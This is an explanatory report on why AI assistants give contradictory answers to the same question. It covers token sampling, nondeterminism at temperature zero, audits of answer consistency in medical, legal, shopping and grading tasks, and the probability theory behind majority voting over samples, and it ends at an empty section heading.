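# Contradictory answers from the same AI system: effects on trust and decisions, and whether to show or resolve them

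## Why the same AI system gives different answers to the same question

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The same assistant can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Often only the phrasing changes, but sometimes the second answer contradicts the first, and a person who has seen both has to decide which to believe, or whether to believe the system at all.

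Designers of an AI assistant can show users its contradictory answers or have the system resolve them first. The better choice depends on why the answers differ, whether agreement between answers is a sign of correctness, and how people react to a source that contradicts itself. The causes matter because a remedy that works for one can fail for another.

### How a model picks each word

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A Claude token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a reference page from the company that makes Claude. To produce the next token, the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability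 is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support system that has received a refund request. Its vocabulary has only four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, and deny the request. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. The probability of looking up the order is 12.18 / 19.13, or 64%.

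The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects escalation. Draws of 0.5 and 0.7 therefore lead to different actions, even though the request and the model are the same. The table gives Hydari and Iqbal's probabilities at three temperatures. The last column, calculated from the others, is the chance that two independent runs pick different tokens (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities).

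| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 68% |

The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores for the next one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token sequences. Many of these mean the same thing, so most differences between runs are harmless. But if one run happens to start with "Yes" and another with "No", each tends to continue in a way that fits its opening. An answer generated this way is one of many different samples that the same prompt can produce.

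### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so at that setting software usually picks the top-scoring token every time. Without a random draw, the same input should give the same output, but it often does not, as Anthropic warns its customers in the same glossary.

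The reason is that computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

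A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up and orders its sums. The scores behind one person's answer therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the differences between batched and solitary runs of a prompt to such near-ties. The varying answers were commonly attributed to the chip's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Horace He argues that this is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives the same result to the last bit.

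Horace He's team asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the texts was not a contradiction.

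When the team substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Operators can therefore get repeatable answers if they accept slower processing, but those answers are no more accurate. A model that scores two answers almost equally is just as uncertain when the software always picks the same one, and the user then has no way to notice the uncertainty.

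Users cannot choose the temperature with many recent models. Anthropic has rejected any non-default value since Claude Opus 4.7, and the restriction also applies to a later model, according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, describes similar limits for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's own interface returns an error if a developer tries to set their temperature, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. In the study, DeepSeek's R1 solved the same problem twice with the temperature nominally at zero. Both final answers were correct and identical, but the visible derivations differed token by token.

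### Differences in what the model reads

Outside a laboratory, people seldom repeat a question exactly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how small changes to a prompt affected the output of two small, older models at temperature zero. With exact repeats, GPT-4o-mini gave a distinct text in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1-8B in 9%. When the prompts were altered, these rates rose to 57% and 27%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made almost every run produce a new text. These figures count any change of wording, so they don't measure how often the answers conflicted. Measuring that requires audits that compare meaning.

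A model also receives more than the question. Its context window, the text it can draw on while it writes, may include the earlier conversation, notes from previous chats, the operator's hidden instructions and documents from a search. A person who asks about a tax rule at the end of a long conversation about France may get a different answer from someone who asks it in a new conversation. Live sources can also change between runs, as when a webpage is updated or a database fails to respond in time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in such cases the second run does not repeat the first, and that fixing the random numbers cannot help.

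Answers can diverge further when the system is an agent, in which a model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. A small early difference can lead to a different search query, then different documents, then a different conclusion. Some systems also run several copies of the model in parallel, called instances, each with its own context and part of the task. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 5 delegates work to subordinate agents more readily than earlier models did, and suggests limiting the number of these agents or specifying when to delegate. If one instance reads a contract and another reads the letters that amended it, they may report different terms without either having made a mistake.

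### Four cases that look alike to the user

A user who sees two conflicting answers cannot tell from the answers alone why they differ. The simplest case is a chance error on a settled fact. For example, the system might date the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 in one answer and to 1684 in another. The second date is wrong, and the user can confirm this in any reference work.

An ambiguous question can also make correct answers look like errors. "What is the population of Paris?" can be answered with about two million, for the city proper, or more than ten million, for the metropolitan area. Both are right, and the conflict disappears once each answer states which area it covers. Taking a vote among sampled answers would discard a correct answer that the user may have wanted.

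A model may also give different answers when the question is a matter of judgement. For example, when asked whether someone should take a lower-paid job to live nearer their parents, it may answer yes in one sample and no in the next, and no fact would settle the question. Much office work requires the same kind of judgement. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) studies models that summarise customer feedback, where there is often no single correct summary.

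Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested questions that depend almost entirely on judgement. They gave five models pairs of options in Italian and asked which was closer in meaning to a third item, with invented words on one side of the comparison. For example, they asked whether *alcolismo* (alcoholism) is closer to "enfi" or to "mavinchi". Human participants also disagreed with one another, on average about as much as a group that splits 71 to 29. Each model answered the items three times, and all three choices matched on 16% to 60% of items, depending on the model, the prompt and the experiment. Coin flips would match on 25%. Some of this variation came from something other than random sampling, because Minerva-7B, which the researchers ran on their own machine without random draws, still matched on only 49% to 58% of items. It may have fallen short of 100%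 because the researchers reshuffled the items before each round or because the model occasionally gave invalid replies.

In the fourth case, the instances have different information in their contexts. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice to give. One instance reads the original lease and answers three months, while another reads a later amendment and answers one month. Each reports its own document accurately. Sampling the first instance more times would only produce more answers of "three months". The remedy is to give one instance both documents.

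In practice, contradictory answers can have several of these causes at once. A doctor's question about a drug dose may be vague about the patient's weight and depend partly on clinical judgement, and the model may also make a factual error in answering it.

### Which differences count as contradictions

Two answers can differ a lot without contradicting each other. In September 2023, researchers studied how ChatGPT's answers vary, using 20 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, two from each of ten subjects. For each question they formed three pairs: two answers to the same wording, an answer to the original wording and one to a paraphrase, and an answer and the reply to a follow-up asking whether it was correct. They sorted the 60 pairs into five types.

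| Type of inconsistency | What differs | Example | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer itself and its supporting details | China or the United States as the country that spends most on international tourism | Yes |
| Detail content | The details, though the main answer and the amount of detail are the same | Coffee in America as a morning ritual, or as a drink with colonial roots | Only if the details conflict |
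| Detail volume | One answer has more supporting details | One answer adds ethical objections to raising a chimpanzee as a child | No |
| Detail expansion | One answer says more about the same detail | Gluten-free products lack nutrients, and may also contain added sugar and fat | No |
| Paraphrase | Only the wording | The fast pace of American life creates demand for coffee, in two phrasings | No |

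Paraphrase was the most common type. The sample is small, comes from a single old model and uses questions chosen to make it fail, so it is more useful for identifying the types than for estimating how common each one is.

From here on, a contradiction means a pair of answers to the same question that cannot both be true or that recommend incompatible actions. Differences in the main answer usually count. The two remarks about coffee don't contradict each other, since both can be true, but two different dates for the same event would, even if the answers reached the same conclusion. An omission is not a contradiction, although it can matter just as much. For example, an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is worse than one that mentions it.

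### Trust, reliance and the two policies

Trust is a person's belief that a source is competent and honest. Researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers measure it by how often people follow the advice or switch to it. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, someone may rate an assistant poorly but still copy its answer because checking would take too long.

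Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user follows 75 of the 80 correct answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers followed, is 75%, and underreliance, the share of correct answers rejected, is about 6%. The user has responded appropriately 80 times, by following 75 correct answers and overriding 5 wrong ones. Suppose the assistant then starts to show its contradictions, and the user grows more cautious, following 60 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Overreliance drops to 25%, but underreliance rises to 25%, and the number of appropriate responses falls from 80 to 75. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind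 of error does. A fall in the user's trust rating would not be enough to judge this, since the rating does not show which answers the user stopped following.

Surfacing means telling or showing users that the system's own answers disagreed. An assistant might display two conflicting answers side by side, or give one and add that two of five samples contradicted it. Resolving means settling the disagreement before the user sees an answer, by taking a vote among samples, checking a source, or synthesizing what several instances found. A system can also do both by settling a disagreement and then reporting it. An assistant that draws only one sample and shows it does neither, because it has no other sample to compare it with.

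## How often deployed assistants contradict themselves when asked again

Users who see only one answer to a question can't tell whether a second would have differed. Researchers test this by asking an assistant the same question several times and comparing the answers. How much the answers differ depends heavily on the task. Two answers to the same medical question seldom directly contradict each other, while a request for product recommendations almost never produces the same list twice.

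### Medical advice

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the websites that patients use (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They asked each assistant 150 questions about breathing problems twice, in separate conversations about ten days apart. Physicians who did not know which model had written the answers then compared each pair, ignoring differences in wording unless these would change what a patient did.

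ChatGPT's two answers gave the same clinical advice for 94.0% of the questions, Gemini's for 89.3% and Grok's for 84.7%. The other pairs differed in urgency, treatment or medication. The physicians called a pair "contradictory" only if its answers gave opposing interpretations or incompatible recommendations, which happened in 0.7% to 3.3% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of the milder cases would also count as contradictions in this report, since a patient cannot both go to hospital now and wait three days for an appointment. The rate of contradiction therefore lies between the physicians' figures and the 6% to 15% of pairs that differed in any clinically important way.

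A third of the questions described emergencies, which is probably far more than patients usually ask about, and the companies may have changed their systems between the two rounds. Consistent advice could also be unsafe, because two answers with the same mistake still counted as consistent. For emergencies, ChatGPT's first answer recommended too little urgency in 8% of cases and Grok's in 22%.

Results from older models vary more. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of research on AI advice about cancer treatment, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeats. In another study, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

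Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* tested ChatGPT-4, another old model, by running the same diagnostic prompt five times. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the top ten suggestions stayed between 69% and 72%, but compared with the first run, 63 rankings had improved, 56 had worsened and 82 had stayed the same. A doctor sees only their own patient's list, where the correct diagnosis might be near the top or much further down.

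Some audits use software to score how similar two answers are. *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information*, which covers a neck condition in infants, reports an average similarity of 0.75 for the wording of repeated answers and 0.92 for their meaning, where 1 is identical, so the answers varied mostly in phrasing. But these scores are a weak test for contradictions, because "this is safe for infants" and "this is unsafe for infants" can score as very similar.

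### Legal questions and document review

The best-known legal audit, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), dates from January 2025 and covers models that companies have since replaced. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model which party should win in 500 cases where a panel of US appeal judges had split, repeating the question for a total of 20 runs per case at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners across the 20 runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

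The changed conclusions were not clearly mistakes. A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The opposing answers gave the same arguments different weight, much as the judges had.

The percentages look far worse than the medical ones partly because a question counted as "unstable" if even one of its 20 answers differed from the others. If a model favours one party 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 answers favours the other party is about 64%, but the chance that two answers differ is only 9.5% (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). For many of the unstable questions, nearly all of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers agreed, so a person who asked twice would have seen a contradiction much less often than the percentages suggest.

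A more recent audit reports both kinds of figure. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven models in October 2026 whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. The models could answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent the same 70 requests five times on each of two days, using two services for every model. At least one label changed in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. The table gives one day's results for each model through its maker's own service.

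| Model | Requests with a changed label (of 70) | Requests with changed evidence (of 70) | Chance that two runs give different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 10.3% |

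The last column counts a move from "Satisfied" to "Cannot determine" as a change, so the rate of direct contradiction is lower than the rate shown there. But some runs reached opposite conclusions. One requirement called for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 cited studies that used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it cited different studies in the same document, with only two tests per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". The other three runs gave "Cannot determine".

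For most models, the evidence changed more often than the label. This matters to an expert who has to check the quoted passages, because two runs can give the same label for different reasons. When Suzuki set reasoning to the minimum on the eight combinations that allowed it, label changes became more common in seven.

Other work tasks have produced steadier answers. In *TESSA* (2026), ChatGPT answered 100 scenarios about compliance with the EU's AI law three times each. Its answers were stable on 98, with one minor and one major variation. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of contract labelling with three repeats, Gemini 3.5 Flash disagreed with itself in 6 of 90 cases under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another. The split appeal cases were hard by design, which probably explains much of the difference.

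### Shopping and search

Recommendations vary far more. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 shopping questions written by real users to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, asking each question three times. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products they shared divided by the total number of different products they listed. Two lists of five that share two products have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25.

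The average overlap between lists from repeated questions was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's lists were about as different from each other as from Google's. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the method counted two names for the same phone as two products.

Volunteers who used the assistants directly got similar results. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a study in which 600 people ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice was under 1 in 100. Still, in certain categories, some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of answers.

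New web pages and software updates explain little of this variation. In March 2026, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, gave four AI search engines each prompt up to ten times. Among answers given within 24 hours of each other, the average overlap in brands was 0.33 to 0.48, depending on product type. The cited sources overlapped about as little within a day as from one day to the next. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) reports much the same for restaurant recommendations, where a two-week gap added no detectable variation beyond that between runs.

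Two different lists of good headphones can both be sound advice, so most of these differences are not contradictions. The conflict is clearer when an assistant names a single winner. ChatGPT called some product the best in 73% of the answers that recommended products, and stated a first-person preference in 79%. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the system, the three repeats differed in whether they called anything the best. A shopper who reads "my pick" has little reason to suspect that asking again may produce a different pick or none.

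### Grading and code

Several audits have found that AI models give different marks to the same work when they grade it again. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the programming homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same score every time, and no student's scores varied by more than one point. GPT-5 did so for 13.0% of the students, and its scores for the same student varied by up to five points. The researchers could set the temperature to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

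*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports that when a grader scored the same submission three times, the highest and lowest scores differed by 6 percentage points on average. About half of the score changes after a student's last round of revision were within this noise, so a higher score did not reliably mean better work.

Other graders were much steadier. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system examined students orally about their programs, and its marks typically varied by only 0.3 points when it graded the same transcript again. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a model graded each response ten times. For 83% of responses, its highest and lowest scores out of 10 were less than 1.5 points apart. A small change in a mark is a contradiction only if it crosses an important threshold, such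 as the pass mark.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly chose the better of two answers. They reversed their choice about 14% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by question. On many of the 29 questions the verdict never changed, while on others it was close to random. Larger models were more consistent in *Jagged Judges* (2026), which repeated each judgement ten times at temperature zero. The verdict changed in 1.1% of cases for Claude 4.6 Opus, 3.7% for GPT-5.4 and 6.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

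Agreement is lowest on questions that have no right answer. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o invented Italian words at temperature zero, it made the same choice all three times on only 32% of items in one experiment. The figure rose to 60% when the prompt told the model to answer as a young native speaker of Italian.

### Reworded questions, opposed statements and challenges

All of these audits repeated the question word for word. Rewording it is a different test, because the new wording may change its meaning. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had consumer complaints rewritten in the voices of different kinds of people, then used two models to check whether the facts had stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged an important change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. If a fact did change, a different decision may be correct. When the text was identical, GPT-4o-mini's new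 decisions matched its earlier ones in 97.2% of cases.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also change an assistant's answer. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) compared grades from one long chat with grades from a fresh chat for each student. Agreement between the two sets was only 0.374, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A student's grade may therefore depend on whether the teacher grades the whole class in one chat or starts a new chat for each student.

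Repeating a question doesn't reveal every contradiction. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, had nine models answer personality questionnaires in the role of human respondents. One model, Llama 4 Scout, gave the same answer to a duplicate question about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people. Yet it agreed with both of two opposed statements, or rejected both, about 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people. Agreeing that one is both talkative and quiet isn't always illogical, since it may depend on the company. Even so, an audit that only repeated questions would have rated Scout as more consistent than people and missed its higher rate of conflicting answers to opposed statements.

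Rewording the questions would not have revealed it either. On a separate set of questions about values, Scout's answers agreed across different wordings about 90% of the time, compared with 100% for the other eight models and about 85% for people.

A challenge such as "are you sure?" differs from both kinds of repeat because the model can see its first answer and the user's doubt. If it then changes its answer, it may have corrected a real error or simply deferred to the user. The reversal doesn't show what the model would have answered in a new conversation. Xiao and colleagues sent no follow-up messages, so their figures include no such reversals. *Jagged Judges* includes tests under pressure, in which verdicts were less stable on items that had divided human annotators, by about 10 to 15 percentage points at every level of pressure.

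### Several instances on one task

Repeated runs also give an idea of how often parallel agents would disagree if each received the same documents and request. In Suzuki's audit, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different labels about 8% of the time. Across five runs, at least one label differed on 11 of the 70 requests, or 16%. Disagreements should therefore be about twice as common in a system that sends the same job to five instances as in one that uses two.

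Instances that search for their own material will probably disagree more. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a shopping question to ChatGPT, the websites cited in two answers overlapped by only 26% on average, so separate instances may well be using different evidence. Variation can also build up when one agent's output feeds another. In *Explain Your Code*, one agent reviewed the student's program and another graded the examination. When both ran again from scratch, the combined grade typically varied by 1.3 points.

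### What users notice

The number of contradictions an audit finds can differ greatly from the number users see. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of advice about a childhood blood disorder, used only the first answer to each question, to resemble a parent's first query. If two answers to the same question conflicted 5% of the time, and one user in 20 asked it again, only one user in 400 would see a conflict.

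This calculation assumes that people ask again at random. In practice, they may ask again because the first answer looked doubtful, and doubtful answers may be the most likely to change. Researchers could use conversation logs to measure how often people regenerate an answer or repeat a question, but they cannot measure this with an audit that sends its own questions. They also cannot use such an audit to count the conflicts that two people, such as the parents of a sick child, find when they ask separately and compare answers.

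Sometimes a user sees two answers without asking twice. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) entered 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care into Google. On 22% of the results pages, an AI Overview appeared together with a featured snippet, a passage Google extracts from a website. The two were inconsistent on 33% of those pages, or about 7% of all queries. Most of the mismatches were in numbers, and few were outright contradictions. Since the snippet comes from a web page, the conflict is between two Google features, not two samples from one model. But a parent who finds two different figures on the same page still has to choose between them, and may not ask anyone else. In a 2024 survey cited in the paper, only 42% of pregnant women said they checked what they found online with their doctors.

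## What agreement between answers can show in theory

Unlike researchers auditing a model, a deployed assistant has no answer key to check its answers against. Its software can sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree, but the count doesn't show which answer is right. Simple arithmetic shows that a 3–0 vote may or may not deserve more confidence than a 2–1 vote, depending on how the model's mistakes are spread over questions.

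### Voting on the final answer

One of the most widely used ways to combine samples is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for problems in arithmetic and common sense. The software first prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It then draws m samples with some randomness, so that the reasoning can take different routes. (Wang and colleagues drew 40.) Finally it sets the reasoning aside, reads off the final answers a₁, …, aₘ, and returns the most common one:

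â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. If five samples end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the software returns 18, and the agreement rate is 60%.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid routes to its right answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to arrive at the same wrong one. Where the wrong answers scatter, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the scatter with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

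C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose three of eight samples are right. If the five wrong ones all differ, the index is 0, and the right answer wins with three votes to one for each wrong answer. If four of the five match, the index is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, and the wrong answer they share wins by four votes to three, even though the samples are just as accurate as before.

### Three independent samples

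The arithmetic is easier for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one possible wrong answer. If a model's samples are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, three samples will all be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all be wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Exactly two will be right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and exactly one will be right 18.9% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.3²).

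The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time (34.3 + 44.1), compared with 70% for a single sample. The three samples are unanimous on 37% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 92.7% of the time (34.3 / 37.0). A two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time (44.1 / 63.0), the same as a single sample, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two.

In general, if each sample is right with probability p and the majority leads by d votes, the majority is right with probability

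1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵈ)

At a given accuracy, the chance that the majority answer is right depends on its lead, not on the total number of votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that at 70% accuracy, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. Two samples that agree, with no others drawn, would be just as reliable because the lead is also two.

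### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

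If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 93.8% with thirteen. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. At 40% accuracy per voter, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters and 22.9% with thirteen.

Larger groups also produce more visible dissent, even when they are reliable. Sasahara and colleagues consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet each side has at least two advisers in 61% of cases. Users shown every vote of such a panel would often see disagreement that gave them almost no reason to doubt the majority.

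### When every sample makes the same mistake

Voters are independent if one voter's error doesn't change the probability that another will err. Samples from a model break this assumption when most or all of them repeat the same mistake, called a shared error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count a wrong answer as a "self-consistent error" only if all 15 samples they draw have the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature zero.

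Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, attribute some consistent errors to misconceptions in the training data and others to systematic failures of reasoning. They contrast these with arbitrary errors, which appear in some randomly sampled answers but not in others. Repeated sampling can expose arbitrary errors but not consistent ones.

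A second hypothetical model gives the same wrong answer every time on 20% of questions. On the rest, each sample is independently right 87.5% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70% (0.8 × 0.875). The table compares the two models over 10,000 questions, with three samples per question.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 3,430 | 5,359 |
| All three wrong | 270 | 2,016 |
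| Two right, one wrong | 4,410 | 2,297 |
| One right, two wrong | 1,890 | 328 |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 92.7% | 72.7% |
| Two-to-one majorities that are right | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| Majority right overall | 78.4% | 76.6% |

Split answers are now more reliable than unanimous ones. Samples never split on a question with a shared error, so a question with a split answer must be among the other 80%, where a two-to-one majority is right 87.5% of the time, as often as a single sample. The unanimous answers include all 2,000 shared errors, plus 16 cases in which independent samples all happened to be wrong.

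Unanimity becomes even less reassuring as the number of samples grows. In this model, a unanimous answer is right 67% of the time with five samples, 51% with ten, and 22% with twenty. This is because twenty right answers in a row are rare on an ordinary question, while a shared error produces the same wrong answer every time.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe a similar effect in police line-ups. They assume that witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, but that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each further identification lowers that probability, because a longer unanimous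 run makes a biased line-up more likely. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant whom every judge had found guilty. This effect is easy to overlook, and people often treat dependent sources as independent.

Shared errors don't always make split answers more accurate than unanimous ones. A third hypothetical model is always right on 50% of questions, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the remaining 40%. Its average accuracy is again 70%, but its unanimous answers are right 78.6% of the time and its split answers only 50%. Its majority answer is right 70% of the time, the same as a single sample. A designer who knows only a model's average accuracy therefore can't tell whether its split answers are more or less likely to be right than its unanimous ones. To find out, someone has to check the answers against a key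 and report accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases.

### Why copies of one model are not independent voters

For any single question, two samples from the same model are independent. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if the prompt and settings stay fixed, each sample is a fresh draw with the same probability of being right, so the binomial arithmetic holds exactly. But this probability varies from question to question, and the user doesn't know it for the question at hand.

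Over many questions, the samples tend to be right or wrong together. In the shared-error example, a sample is wrong 30% of the time overall. But if the first sample is wrong, the second is wrong 71% of the time, because the question is then more likely to be one of the bad 20%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this through common causes. Jurors who never speak to one another may still have heard the same misleading witness. Copies of a model have far more in common than jurors do, since they share their training and usually the prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that, in five openly available models, a stable tendency to give particular wrong answers to each question explained nearly all the agreement among wrong samples.

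The optimistic conclusion therefore needs two assumptions that do not hold at the same time, namely that the samples are independent and that they are right more often than wrong. The samples are independent if the common causes are held fixed, for instance by looking at one question at a time, but on some questions they are wrong more often than right. They are right more often than wrong when averaged over all questions, but then they are no longer independent.

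Unless both conditions hold, the accuracy of a majority vote has a limit. As the software draws more samples, the share of majority answers that are right approaches the share of questions on which the model is right more often than wrong, which is 80% in the shared-error example. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a similar result for human juries. As a jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the hair is convincing evidence, adding jurors will not make a correct verdict more likely.

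*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for roughly how many independent voters are equivalent to n correlated ones, judged by how much the vote share varies. If γ is the correlation between any two voters' being right, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)γ). In the shared-error example, γ is 0.58, so three samples count as about 1.4 independent votes, and no number of samples counts as more than about 1.7. Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ, and the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives one estimate of how much they differ.

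The software also cannot find the shared errors by studying the splits more closely. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time and one that it gets right 30% of the time both produce splits of about seven to three. Taking more samples lets the software measure the proportions more precisely, but does not show which side is right. Telling the two questions apart requires something from outside the samples, such as a document, a calculation or a model that makes different mistakes.

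### Grouping answers by meaning

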